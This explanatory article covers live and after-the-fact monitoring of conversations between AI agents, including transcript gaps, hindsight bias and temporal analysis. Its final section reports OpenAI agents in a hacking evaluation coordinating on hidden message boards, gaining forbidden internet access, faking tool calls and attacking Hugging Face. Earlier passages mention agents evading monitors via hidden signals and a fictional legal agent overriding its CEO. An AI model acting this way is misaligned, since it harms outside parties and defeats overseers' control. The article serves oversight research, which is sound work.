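# Monitoring conversations between AI agents in real time: what analysis after the fact misses and what live evaluation requires

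## What is a conversation between AI agents, and what does it mean to monitor it live?

In a conversation between AI agents, two or more programs, each driven by a large language model, exchange messages to work together on a task or argue over a question. People may read the messages, but the agents write them for one another. Monitoring the conversation live means analysing it while it is still going on, early enough for somebody to stop or correct it. Most researchers judge the result only after the conversation has ended.

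An agent here is a language model running in a loop, which distinguishes it from a single prompt and reply. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, break the loop into steps: the model plans how to advance its task, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and starts again. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), the AI company's account of its own product, defines agents more briefly as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop".

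Two agents form a multi-agent system when one can affect what the other does or knows. The link may be a message in plain English, a structured call from one program to another, or a file that both can edit. Reid and colleagues count two running copies of the same agent as two agents because each has its own context, the text the model reads when it writes. They also spoke with representatives of Australian and other firms in mid-2026 and found that businesses seldom connected agents on purpose. The main exception was coding tools, in which one agent often starts several workers. Elsewhere, one agent typically handed a task to the next and took no further part, which is hardly a conversation.

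### Ways of joining agents

In a debate, every agent answers the same question, reads what the others wrote and answers again, for a fixed number of rounds or until the group agrees. In *The Social Laboratory*, Reza (2025) had two debaters and a moderator argue over contested topics for three, five or seven rounds. Larger panels are also common. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) compared teams of three with teams of seven.

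In some systems, a manager agent delegates work to specialists. In Anthropic's research product, for example, a lead agent reads the user's question, plans the research and starts several subagents, typically three to five, which search in parallel and send back condensed findings. In the version Anthropic described in 2025, the subagents could not coordinate with one another. The lead agent waited for all of them to finish before continuing, and it could not redirect a subagent that had strayed from its task.

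Agents can also share a message board and never address each other directly. *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025) describes a system in which a control unit looks at the messages on the board and picks the agents to write next, and a "decider" agent ends the cycle once the board holds enough for a solution. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) repeats a common, finer classification into four structures (layered, centralised, decentralised and shared message pool), and *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes a simple sequence, where each agent passes its result to the next.

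Where a monitor has to look depends on how the agents are arranged. In a debate, the end of each round is a natural point to measure. With a manager, a monitor that reads only the manager's messages sees summaries of the other agents' work. A board keeps all public messages in one place but may not show who has read which ones.

### What a transcript records and omits

The transcript is the recorded sequence of turns, and a turn is one message or action by one agent. *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) represents a conversation of N turns as τ = (t₁, …, t_N), where each turn t consists of the role of the agent that acted, the action, and the visible content that resulted. Better logs also record the time and the recipients.

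These fields leave out much of what happens. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), a survey, formally describes a cycle in which each agent forms a plan from its current beliefs and its goal, turns the plan into an action, broadcasts a message to its neighbours, and then updates its memory and beliefs. The neighbours receive the message but not the plan or beliefs, which are also missing from a transcript of messages unless the system logs the model's private reasoning. Tool results can be missing too, as when a subagent reads twenty web pages and passes on only four lines.

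An objection posted on a board doesn't influence other agents until they read it, and agents may read messages in a different order from the one in which they were written. If a transcript records only when messages were written, an agent can appear to have ignored an objection it had never seen.

Logging everything would close some of these gaps, but it would be expensive. Anthropic's multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as an ordinary chat. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a bank that uses agents to sign up clients. Logging every model call, reasoning step, tool use and exchange between agents would make storage and processing impractically expensive, and some of the data sits with other companies that do not share it. Privacy is another reason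 to log less. Anthropic tracks its agents' decision patterns and interaction structures without monitoring the contents of individual conversations.

### Three agents choose a supplier

In an invented example, a food manufacturer lets three agents choose a supplier of rubber seals for its machines. One agent is responsible for price, one for delivery and one for compliance with safety rules. In turn 1, the price agent proposes Alder, which is 12 per cent cheaper than Birch. In turn 2, the delivery agent agrees because Alder can ship within three weeks. In turn 3, the compliance agent objects that Alder's food-safety certificate expired in June, and proposes Birch. In turn 4, the price agent replies that Alder is an established firm and that renewals are usually a formality. In turn 5, the delivery agent points out that two of the three agents already favour Alder and that time is short. In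 turn 6, the compliance agent writes that these are fair points and that it now supports Alder. In turn 7, the price agent places the order.

Alder had not renewed its certificate. The objection was correct and nobody refuted it, but by turn 6 no agent was still defending it.

Turn 6, taken alone, is a courteous message with nothing wrong in it. Suppose now that the price agent had produced a renewed certificate in turn 4. Turn 6 could stay the same, word for word, and it would be a sensible change of mind. Whether the compliance agent learned something or merely gave way depends on what the other two wrote between its objection and its withdrawal. A dynamic is social in this sense: it is a property of the relation between turns by different agents, and no single message shows it. A filter that checked messages one at a time would probably pass all seven. (Words like "object" and "give way"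 describe the pattern of the messages here. Reid and colleagues attach the same reservation to their own vocabulary, and imply nothing about human-like understanding or intent.)

Real systems produce the same pattern. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a case in which a minority view collapsed after agents criticised one another's work, and classes it as pressure to align suppressing a correct signal. Pitre and colleagues looked for such patterns on a larger scale, running 7,300 tasks that ranged from medical questions to coding. Of these, 3,543 ended in a wrong result, and the researchers built a catalogue of communication failures from the 3,211 that had gone through more than one round. They then compared failed debates with 500 successful ones. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35 per cent, but premature consensus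 occurred in 71 per cent of the failed debates and 20 per cent of the successful ones.

Some of that contrast is built into the categories. Another of the categories, failure to recover from an error, is very close to the outcome, because a group that repairs its mistakes will mostly end up with the right answer. Premature consensus has this problem to a lesser degree, since agreement is more likely to look premature when the group settles on something false.

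### Following the conversation as it unfolds

A conversation's prefix is the part that has happened so far. After turn 6 of the supplier exchange, the prefix consists of turns 1 to 6, and the order has not gone out. Online analysis uses only the prefix. Post-hoc analysis uses the finished conversation, here all seven turns, and often the outcome as well, in this case a delivery of seals that the manufacturer cannot use. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares post-hoc analysis to an aircraft's black box and online analysis to its cockpit alarm.

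Zhang and colleagues define the difference formally. A post-hoc method takes all of τ, knowing that the run failed, and returns the turn at which the decisive error happened and the agent responsible. An online method runs after every turn k. It takes only (t₁, …, t_k) and returns either "continue" or "alarm", and with an alarm it also returns a suspected turn and agent. An alarm after turn k makes it possible to intervene before turn k + 1. Zhang and colleagues point out that running a post-hoc method on prefixes is not equivalent, because the method was trained on the assumption that the run had failed, and in a live conversation nobody knows that yet.

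They use "decisive error" to mean, roughly, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. This definition suits a faulty calculation or a malformed command better than it suits the supplier exchange. There, the compliance agent could have saved the purchase by standing firm in turn 6, but so could the price agent, by checking the certificate in turn 4. Reid and colleagues observe that some failures of multi-agent systems can't be located at a single point. Social failures are probably among them.

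Online analysis may consist of a single check, for example just before any order above a certain sum. Streaming evaluation, a more demanding form, updates its scores as each turn arrives. Huang and colleagues' method is an example, although they designed it for agents that carry out tasks with tools, not for groups in discussion. After each step t, it computes r_t, an estimate of the probability that the run will fail within the next H steps, and it gives a warning the first time r_t reaches a set threshold. If H is infinite, r_t estimates the probability of failure at any later point.

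The monitor is the program or model that reads the prefix and scores it or raises the alarm. It can be a language model. Zhang and colleagues trained one with seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards, while Huang and colleagues use a compact neural network and don't call a language model when scoring. A judge model is a language model that scores text written by others. It can serve as a monitor if it gets only the prefix, but researchers mostly give it finished conversations. An intervention is any step taken in response to an alarm. In the supplier exchange, a person could hold back the order, or the monitor could add a message after turn 6 asking for the current certificate.

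Researchers can also test an online method on old transcripts by feeding it one turn at a time and hiding the later turns. This shows what the method could have noticed and when, but not whether stepping in would have helped, because the recorded agents never receive the warning.

### What live analysis is for

People analyse live agent conversations for different purposes, and a tool that suits one purpose can be poor for another.

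Research measurement aims to describe how groups of agents behave. Reza, for instance, studies the interaction itself and computes measures for every round, including how varied the arguments are. In the seven-round debates, this variety was greatest in the first round and then fell, which a score for the final positions cannot show. Such work requires knowing the order of events, but researchers can usually compute the measures afterward, unless the experiment calls for changing something halfway through.

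Quality control checks whether a running system still does its job. Ordinary software often produces an error message when something goes wrong, but according to *MAESTRO* (2026), a suite of tests for multi-agent systems, faulty runs of these systems frequently finish without any hard error signal. In an example from early versions of Anthropic's system, the lead agent sent out a vague instruction to research the semiconductor shortage. One subagent studied the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. Each subagent was working normally, and the fault lay in how their work overlapped. A monitor that compared the subagents while they searched could have prevented the duplication. Anthropic used detailed tracing in production to find out why agents had failed.

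Safety oversight is concerned with harm, including harm to people outside the conversation. Srikumar and Nguyen describe its aim as observing agents, detecting failures and stepping in before things go wrong. They recall an incident in March 2026, when an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. Delay is the main danger because, as Reid and colleagues warn, a failure can spread through a system of agents faster than a person can react. They also list agents that evade monitoring by coordinating through hidden signals. Because of that possibility, safety overseers cannot take messages at face value the way quality reviewers usually can. The Australian AI Safety Institute's *When AI agents interact* advises organisations to evaluate interacting agents together as a system, and to agree on monitoring and escalation points with their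 partners before the agents interact in a shared environment.

### How such conversations are usually evaluated

The simplest way to evaluate a conversation between agents is to check the final answer. *MAMath-Bench* (2026), a test of agent teams on mathematical problems, does this and also measures whether the agents passed through the intermediate steps of a reference solution. The two measures often give conflicting results. One debate system, Debate4MATH, scored well above a rival on final answers but did not consistently retain the intermediate steps. The model Qwen3-Omni did comparatively well on the steps but had weaker answers.

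Rating the whole transcript takes more into account. In *ProtocolBench* (2025), a judge model receives the question, the correct answer and the full log of the agents' messages, and gives one mark out of five. Full marks require a correct answer and clear, complete communication, while a team that reasoned soundly but made a late mistake can get a three. The supplier exchange might well get a three, but a reader couldn't tell from the mark that the problem was at turn 6. Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, found a similar limit in simulated meetings and debates, where a language model writes the lines of all the human participants. Rating whole conversations from 1 to 10 did not reveal differences between real and simulated talk that appeared once they counted particular behaviours, such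 as interruptions and evasive answers, turn by turn.

Failure analysis means reading the transcripts of unsuccessful runs and classifying what went wrong. The best-known scheme comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), which identified 14 kinds of failure from a close reading of 150 transcripts, then used a judge model to help label more than 1,600. The study's human annotators agreed closely with one another, but judge models do not always agree. When *MAESTRO* gave several of them the same final responses and correct answers, they attributed the failures to different causes. Of the usual methods, only failure analysis would be likely to pick out turn 6 of the supplier exchange, and it would do so some time after the seals had arrived.

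## What does an analysis made after the conversation lose?

The complaint that post-hoc analysis misses temporal dynamics, the changes from one turn to the next, combines four losses with different causes. Analysts may average over the turns and so discard their order. Knowing the ending may bias how they read the middle. The records may be incomplete or false. And by the time anyone reads them, it is too late to step in. Only this last loss comes from the delay itself. Analysts can reduce the others, sometimes to nothing, while still working from old transcripts. For example, weeks after the seals had arrived, a patient reader could still find turn 6 of the supplier exchange.

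### Averaging over the turns

Suppose five agents discuss a proposal and vote after each of four rounds. The number of yes votes runs 2, 3, 4, 5 in one discussion and 5, 2, 2, 5 in another. Both series average 3.5 and end in unanimity, so a study that reports average support or final agreement gives the two groups the same result.

Support in the 2, 3, 4, 5 group grows by one vote a round, which takes as few as three changes of mind. In the other group, all the agents agree at the start, three then withdraw their support, and unanimity returns only in the last round, which takes at least six changes. Anyone deciding how far to trust the second group's verdict would want to know why three agents withdrew their support after round 1 and whether anybody had answered their objections by round 4.

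The vote counts are already a summary. Between rounds 2 and 3 of the second discussion, the count stays at two. Every agent may have kept its vote, or both supporters may have switched to opposing while two opponents switched to supporting. Only a record of each agent's vote can show which happened.

An analyst who tracked only a running average would miss the difference between the two groups even when watching live, because the average would be 3.0 for both after round 3 and 3.5 for both after round 4. A chart of the votes in each round would show the full difference, even if it were drawn a year later. Reza's measures of argument variety are also taken round by round.

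Order matters in another way when agents write to one another privately. If agent A writes to B and B then writes to C, B can pass on A's information to C. If B writes to C before hearing from A, nothing from A can reach C by this route. A diagram that adds up all the messages looks the same in both cases, with one link from A to B and one from B to C.

*Temporal Networks* (Holme and Saramäki, 2011), a review of research on networks whose links are active only at certain times, uses the same pattern to explain why such networks need their own methods. In an ordinary network, if A connects to B and B connects to C, then A connects to C through B. This may not hold once the links have times. In the review's example, a disease that starts at one end of a small group never reaches the other end, while a disease that starts at the far end infects everybody. Summing the links over time into a single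 network hides this difference.

*Higher-Order Aggregate Networks in the Analysis of Temporal Networks* (2015) explains that when links have a direction, as messages do, node a can influence node c through the links (a, b) and (b, c) only if (a, b) came first. A chain of links in the right order is called a time-respecting path, and whether one exists also depends on the starting time. For example, information that agent A has at turn 1 may be able to reach agent C even if something A learns at turn 5 cannot.

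This can change who gets the blame. Suppose the supplier exchange had a fourth agent that places the orders and receives messages only from the price agent. The compliance agent tells the price agent about the expired certificate, but the price agent has already sent its recommendation, so the ordering agent could not have known. A diagram of who wrote to whom would still show a path from the compliance agent to the ordering agent, making it look as though the ordering agent ignored the warning.

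Data on people suggest that summing contacts over time makes spreading look more direct than it was. *Temporal networks of face-to-face human interactions* (2013) simulates an infection spreading along recorded contacts between people and compares its actual path with the shortest path through the summed network. The actual paths had more intermediaries, because an infection can only follow contacts in the order they happened. An analyst who traces an idea through a summed network of agents should expect the same error.

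Ignoring message order isn't always a serious error. Holme and Saramäki grant that a static network always loses information, but say the loss is sometimes too small to justify a more complicated analysis. If contacts happen at random times, in proportion to the strength of each link, a weighted static network works fairly well. Among agents, the effect of ignoring order depends largely on who reads what. In a debate where every agent reads every message after each round, there are no private routes to reconstruct, so the message-order problem nearly disappears, though the voting problem remains. With a manager and several subagents, or with private channels, the whole interpretation can depend on message order.

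A common partial fix is to divide the transcript into time intervals and add up the messages within each. This preserves the broad development of the conversation, but if A's message to B and B's message to C fall into the same interval, the analyst can't tell which came first. Even a full time-respecting path from A to C shows only that information could have travelled along it. Somebody has to read B's message to find out whether B passed the information on.

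An analysis made after the conversation can still recover much about how it unfolded over time. *Fast Response or Silence* (2026) studies archived posts from Moltbook, a public social network for AI agents. It measures the persistence of a conversation by whether a post gets a direct reply and, if so, how quickly, and its method allows for posts that had no reply yet when the archive ended. It also measures how deep the threads go, how they branch, and whether agents return to threads they had left. These measurements require time stamps and reply links, and could not have been reconstructed if the platform had kept only daily totals.

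### Knowing how it ended

An analyst with the full transcript can keep every turn in order and still see something that was not visible at the time. Statistics has an exact way of putting this. Suppose that an agent is in some hidden state at each turn, and that the analyst has to infer the state from what the agent writes. Filtering estimates

P(state at t | turns 1 to t),

the probability of the state given everything up to that moment. Smoothing estimates

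P(state at t | all turns),

which also uses what came later. *Consistent estimation of the filtering and marginal smoothing distributions* (2015) defines both for hidden Markov models. In these models the next state depends only on the present one, and each observation depends only on the state at that moment. A live monitor can only filter, while a post-hoc analyst can do either.

A small example shows the size of the gap. Suppose an agent is either open, meaning it weighs arguments on their merits, or conforming, meaning it goes along with the others. The probability that it is conforming at its first turn is 0.1, and the probability that it switches state between turns is also 0.1, in either direction. At each turn, an open agent agrees with the group with probability 0.5 and a conforming agent with probability 0.9. The agent agrees with the group in all of its first four turns.

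After the first turn, the probability that the agent is conforming is 0.1 × 0.9 divided by (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5), or about 0.17. Before the second turn, the monitor must allow for a switch, which changes the probability to 0.17 × 0.9 + 0.83 × 0.1, or about 0.23. After the second agreeing turn, the best possible live estimate is 0.23 × 0.9 divided by (0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.5), or about 0.35.

Two more agreeing turns follow. *Stochastic Analysis Seminar on Filtering Theory* (2014) gives the general formula for using them, which multiplies the live estimate for each state by the probability of the later observations given that state, then rescales the results to add up to one. The probability of two further agreeing turns is about 0.72 if the agent was conforming at turn 2 and about 0.32 if it was open. This gives 0.35 × 0.72 = 0.252 for conforming and 0.65 × 0.32 = 0.208 for open. The two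 add up to 0.460, so the estimate for conforming at turn 2 rises from 0.35 to 0.252 / 0.460, or about 0.55.

The same calculation for every turn gives these chances that the agent is conforming:

| Turn | Estimate made live | Estimate made after turn 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

Both columns are correct, but they answer different questions, and *Modeling dependency between operational risk losses and macroeconomic variables* (2026), which uses these models for financial risk, warns against confusing the two. This confusion becomes a problem when a researcher grades a live monitor against the right-hand column. Suppose the threshold is a probability of one half. With hindsight the agent crosses it at turn 2, while the monitor crosses it at turn 3 and so appears to be a turn late. But a monitor with exactly the right model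 and perfect arithmetic would also have crossed at turn 3.

Later turns can also lower the estimate. If the agent had disagreed in turns 3 and 4, the estimate for turn 2 would have dropped to about 0.09. Those two turns have four possible outcomes, and the average of the four resulting estimates, weighted by each outcome's probability under the model, is again 0.35. So using later turns doesn't bias the analysis towards finding conformity early.

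The bias comes from choosing which conversations to study. If discussions that end badly are mostly those in which the agreement continued, a collection of failures will contain many cases of 0.55 and few of 0.09, and the early signs will look clearer than they were. Such collections are common. For example, Zhang and colleagues point out that Who&When, a set of annotated agent transcripts, contains only failed runs.

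More evidence can also leave the analyst less certain. *Hidden Markov models for stochastic thermodynamics* (2015) describes how later observations improve on the live estimate. They do so on average, but here they move the analyst's estimate from 0.35 to 0.55, which is closer to even odds.

The discussion so far assumes an ideal reasoner. Once people know an outcome, they also overstate how likely it had looked beforehand. Psychologists have studied this hindsight bias since a 1975 paper by Baruch Fischhoff. Judge models now do much of the reading of transcripts, so it matters whether they share this bias.

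Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested several models on 90 short everyday situations, each with two possible results. The models estimated the probability of a result once without knowing what had happened, and once after being told the result and instructed to set it aside and predict from the situation alone. If the models had hindsight bias, as people do, the second estimate would be higher. It was slightly lower on average for three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the Google model tested at two settings. When Jhang removed only the instruction to set the result aside, estimates rose by 3.9 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and by 0.9 for the Google model at its higher setting.

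So the instruction had some effect, and the models may even have overcorrected. Jhang does not claim to know why, but mentions the wording of the question and the models' possible familiarity with the published test items. The situations are also far shorter than an argument among agents. The safest reading is that nobody can assume judge models have a fixed bias and correct for it by subtracting it.

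Telling a judge model to forget how the conversation ended is probably not a reliable safeguard. Finance researchers face the same problem when they test a model's forecasts on years its training data already covered. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) concludes from its experiments that prompting is an unpromising way to keep a model from using later information, though models that reason at length did substantially better. The secure solution in finance is to train separate models on text from before a given date, which takes a great deal of computing.

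Hindsight is much easier to avoid when studying conversations. A post-hoc study can mostly avoid it by giving the judge model only the conversation up to the turn being judged, as in a test of an online method on old transcripts, though the judge must then run once for each turn. This prefix must not reveal the outcome. A "failed run" label on the first line would reveal it, and so would any indication to the judge that all the transcripts in the set are failures.

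### Missing and unreliable records

Time stamps and prefixes don't help with events that nobody recorded. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much is lost when records are incomplete. They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems and stored both what each agent produced and what it received, including instructions and messages from other agents. They then used automated methods to name the agent responsible for each failure and the step at which the failure became inevitable.

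The best method that worked from the record alone found the right step in 30 per cent of cases, but in only 17 per cent without the agents' inputs and the description of the system. Its success at naming the agent responsible fell less, from 66 to 54 per cent. Locating the moment of failure seems to need more context than identifying the agent, which is a problem for the study of dynamics, where timing is usually what matters. Chen and colleagues also reviewed the 184 failures in Who&When, whose logs contain only outputs, and judged that in at least 21 per cent of them a developer could not reliably tell what had gone wrong.

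Good records also have limits. Even with everything available, the method missed the right step in seven cases out of ten. The human experts did not find the task easy either. Before they discussed the cases, their agreement on the step was 0.64, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

A live monitor that receives only the messages can see no more of an agent's instructions than someone who reads those messages a month later. Waiting adds the risk that material disappears in the meantime. An agent may overwrite its memory, a web page it relied on may change, or a temporary workspace may be deleted at the end of a run. The records that remain may also be incomplete or false. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examined an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, estimates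 that the investigators had a bit over 90 per cent of the relevant message-board activity, and that agents had faked some tool calls in about 7 per cent of the transcripts.

The remedy is to decide before the conversation what to store, and to store it where the agents can't change it. The recording has to happen during the conversation, but it doesn't require judging what the agents are doing. A team that recorded everything carefully could give its later analysts most of what they need without running a monitor.

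### The lost chance to act

No improvement in post-hoc method can prevent waste or harm that occurs before the diagnosis. Even if the analyst has every turn in order and the agents' inputs, and reads one prefix at a time, Alder still has the order. Zhang and colleagues add that by the time a diagnosis arrives, the agents have kept using tool calls and outside resources on a run that had already failed, and may have caused side effects that nobody can undo.

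How much is lost by waiting depends on whether the harm can be undone and whether the conversation will be repeated. If three agents draft a report and agree on a wrong figure, an editor can correct it the next morning, and little is lost. A payment to a fraudster or the publication of a secret often can't be undone. If a manufacturer's agents choose a supplier every week, the manufacturer can study Monday's bad decision and change their instructions before the following Monday, so only one order is affected. A conversation that happens only once gives no such chance to apply what the analysis found.

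How much a later analysis loses also depends on how much opportunity the company had to intervene during the conversation. Seven turns between language models may take less than a minute. If the alarm goes to a person who reads it after the order has gone out, the live monitor gives the company no more than a post-hoc analysis would. To act between turn 6 and turn 7, the company needs something that pauses the agents automatically or a rule that large orders wait for approval.

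For research purposes, a developer can recover part of the chance to act by restarting software agents from a saved point, which isn't possible with people in a meeting. One method tested by Chen and colleagues picked out suspicious steps, re-ran the system from there and checked what would have happened under different conditions. The share of correctly located steps rose from 30 to 33 per cent. The gain is modest, and because language models vary from run to run, a different ending in the replay may be partly due to chance. Still, a replay lets an analyst test alternatives after the fact, although it can't undo what the agents have already done, such as placing an order.

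### The case for waiting

Someone who mainly wants to understand a conversation, not stop it, has good reasons to wait, because the evidence is better at the end. *Stochastic Analysis Seminar on Filtering Theory* notes that estimates made with all the observations give a more plausible path through the hidden states than live estimates do. The outcome is also evidence. Whether the compliance agent was right to give way at turn 6 depends on whether Alder had renewed its certificate, which may come out only later. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, the method that found the right step in 30 per cent of cases found it in 26 per cent when it was not given the correct answer to the task.

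Post-hoc analysts also have more time to think. An online method has to reach a verdict before the next turn or delay the agents. Post-hoc analysts can use a larger model, consult an expert on food-safety certificates, or reread the transcript after changing their minds about what to look for. When someone identifies a new category of failure, they can also check older transcripts for it.

Several people can code the same transcript independently, as the experts working with Chen and colleagues did, and measure their agreement before they settle the doubtful cases together. A person who watches live and makes one quick call leaves nothing comparable. (An automatic monitor does better on this score, since anyone can run it again on the stored prefixes.)

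Feedback given during a conversation can also change how it proceeds. *OnGoal* (Coscia, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a chat program that shows users, as they talk to a language model, how well its replies meet the goals they have expressed. According to the paper, most tools for visualising conversations work after the fact. In its study, 20 people did a writing task either with this feedback or with an ordinary chat window. Those with the feedback spent less time and effort on reaching their goals and tried new ways of prompting the model.

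If showing participants the measurements changes how they write, that is a success for a product, but it would spoil the data for a researcher who wants to know how people normally write to a chatbot. This objection doesn't apply to a monitor that reads a copy of the messages and reports to nobody in the conversation, because it leaves the conversation unchanged until somebody acts on an alarm.

*Targeted and Traceable Investigation of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogue* (Hua, Coscia and Endert, 2026) illustrates what patient reading can achieve and its limits. The paper uses material from the VAST Challenge 2026, a contest in visual data analysis. In the contest's scenario, a fictitious property technology firm, TenantThread, has secretly agreed to a merger that nobody may announce before 6 pm on 5 June 2046, but the news appears on social media at about 5 pm that day. Contestants receive the internal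 communications of the firm's AI agents, which handle its legal affairs, public relations and social media, among other things. The communications cover 13 daily rounds from 17 May to 4 June and 10 hourly rounds on the day of the leak. Contestants must work out which decisions led to the release, how the agents' behaviour differed from usual, and whether there were signs beforehand.

Hua and colleagues turned each of the 23 rounds into a text document and had a language model extract statements of the form "subject, relation, object". The statements form a knowledge graph, a network of agents, firms and events linked by their relations. The investigators looked for densely connected nodes, searched for names they already had reason to suspect, and picked an agent to examine, rather than reading everything. The software then collapsed the region around that agent into a single node with a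 written summary aimed at the contest's question. The investigators could trace any sentence of the summary back to the statements behind it and to the original round.

That route back is essential. *Semantic Bundling* (Coscia, Hua and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the technique, warns that a language model may supply a plausible motive connecting two people when no document supports it. The software matches sentences to statements by how well they fit together, so a link shows the reader where to check but does not prove the sentence.

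The investigation produced a clear account of events. On 23 May the social media agent posted from its personal account that "next week is going to be even more interesting", and nobody reacted. On 29 May it posted again and tagged the chief executives of both merging firms, without disclosing any terms. On 5 June a journal called SaltWind published the merger at about 5 pm. The legal agent then overrode the chief executive's order to stay silent, arguing that the secret was already out, and told the public relations intern agent to publish the official press release. The intern agent did not publish it before 6 pm. The legal and social media agents confirmed the merger from their personal accounts, while the agent responsible for trust on the platform refused to post despite repeated urging.

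This account of dynamics, with a sequence, several actors and a reversal, came entirely from finished transcripts. It is weaker as evidence for the method. Hua and colleagues report that the graph saved them time and made it easier to attribute actions to the right agent, but they give no accuracy figure and don't compare their results with any other method. Twenty-three rounds are also few enough for a determined person to read them all.

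The graph keeps the date of each document, so it preserves the order of events. But the software merges statements that mean the same thing, so a claim repeated in five rounds could look like a claim made once. The technique is also not ready for use during a conversation, because Coscia, Hua and colleagues designed it for collections that are fixed in advance and contain no more than about a thousand documents.

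Hindsight is the harder problem, because the investigators knew that there had been a leak, on which day, and about what. In the post of 23 May, a social media agent promised an interesting week, which is close to what it was there to do. The post looks like a first sign of trouble to someone who knows about the leak, but Hua and colleagues themselves think it was probably too vague to alarm anyone at the time. They regard the post of 29 May as a signal that anyone watching could have read. They may be right, but they do not trace how SaltWind learned of the merger, so even a prompt reaction to that post might not have prevented the leak. To find out whether either post was a usable warning, somebody would have to build the graph using only the rounds up to the day of that post, and show it to people who had never heard of the leak, mixed in with graphs from firms where nothing leaked.

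## What happened when a large group of agents was understood only afterwards?

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a given flaw in a piece of software. The company meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found one another on an improvised message board inside its systems. METR counted over 70,000 messages and files that they exchanged there in about five days, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. OpenAI staff had found such a board weeks earlier, but they did not learn of their agents' part in the attack until a week after it ended.

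Two accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report covers events from April to July. The other account comes from a joint independent investigation by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. Information about the warnings in May and June therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI itself.

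### From the first message to the disclosure

The table combines the two accounts, with times in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or decided |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One agent posts a request for a missing file, the first known message | Nothing known |
| Late May | More agents post, and some reach the internet | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using the board and sees forbidden internet access |
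| 27 June | Agents scan OpenAI's research network | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to ExploitGym and the board, and advise that the evaluation need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Heavy traffic from agents brings down the service that hosts the board | Staff investigate, take the service offline and start a repaired copy |
| 7–8 July | Agents set up new boards | OpenAI resumes the evaluations on 7 July |
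| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face shuts them out on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face discloses a break-in. OpenAI, as a customer, asks whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | Agents push further into OpenAI's own systems | A monitoring alert arrives at 12:03, and staff begin stopping the evaluation at 17:37 |
| 20 July | | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and informs Hugging Face |
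| 21 July | | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly |

The accounts agree on the main events but differ on some times. OpenAI puts the first entry on the main July board at 16:01 on 8 July, while METR dates the board from 23:00. Both may be right, because METR describes an agent that made test entries for about seven hours before it wrote anything for others to read. OpenAI probably counts the first entry and METR the first message. METR also mentions a smaller board that was in use by 17:00.

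The detection delay depends on what the monitor was supposed to detect, because that determines when the count starts. The seven hours hardly matter here. The alert of 27 June came 46 days after the first message in May. The alert of 19 July came eleven days after the new board opened and eight days after the attack began.

The agents' activity on Hugging Face may also have begun earlier than OpenAI's report suggests. An independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found evidence that agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site from 13 May, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the 13 May event. Its report does mention an agent using somebody else's login to look for a file, but the researchers who reviewed the evidence thought the probing went further. They found no sign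 that it led to a break-in.

### Receiving an alert and understanding it

The staff who handled the alert of 27 June traced the network scan to an evaluation and recognised that its agents were using a message board. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI gives no reason, but staff probably thought the test explained the alert, since agents taking a hacking test can be expected to set off hacking alarms.

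They had not grasped, or had not passed on, that agents from separate runs were now working together and that their collaboration could outlast any single run. More than a week later, after the outage, the OpenAI leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents still did not know about the board or how important its messages were.

When OpenAI intervened on 5 July, staff took the service offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and closed the flaws they knew about. This was a prompt and fairly thorough response to a security breach, but it did little about the agents' readiness to look for one another. They had a new board about a day after the evaluations restarted. OpenAI adds that some of the July agents came from a model trained during the weeks when the earlier board existed.

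The three alerts for which OpenAI gives dates (27 June, 5 July and 19 July) came from a network scan, an outage and unusual account activity. None came from a program that read the agents' messages. The 19 July alert concerned separate activity inside OpenAI's own systems, not the attack on Hugging Face. It prompted a search, and the next day OpenAI's staff discovered the connection when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. It took records from both companies to explain what had happened.

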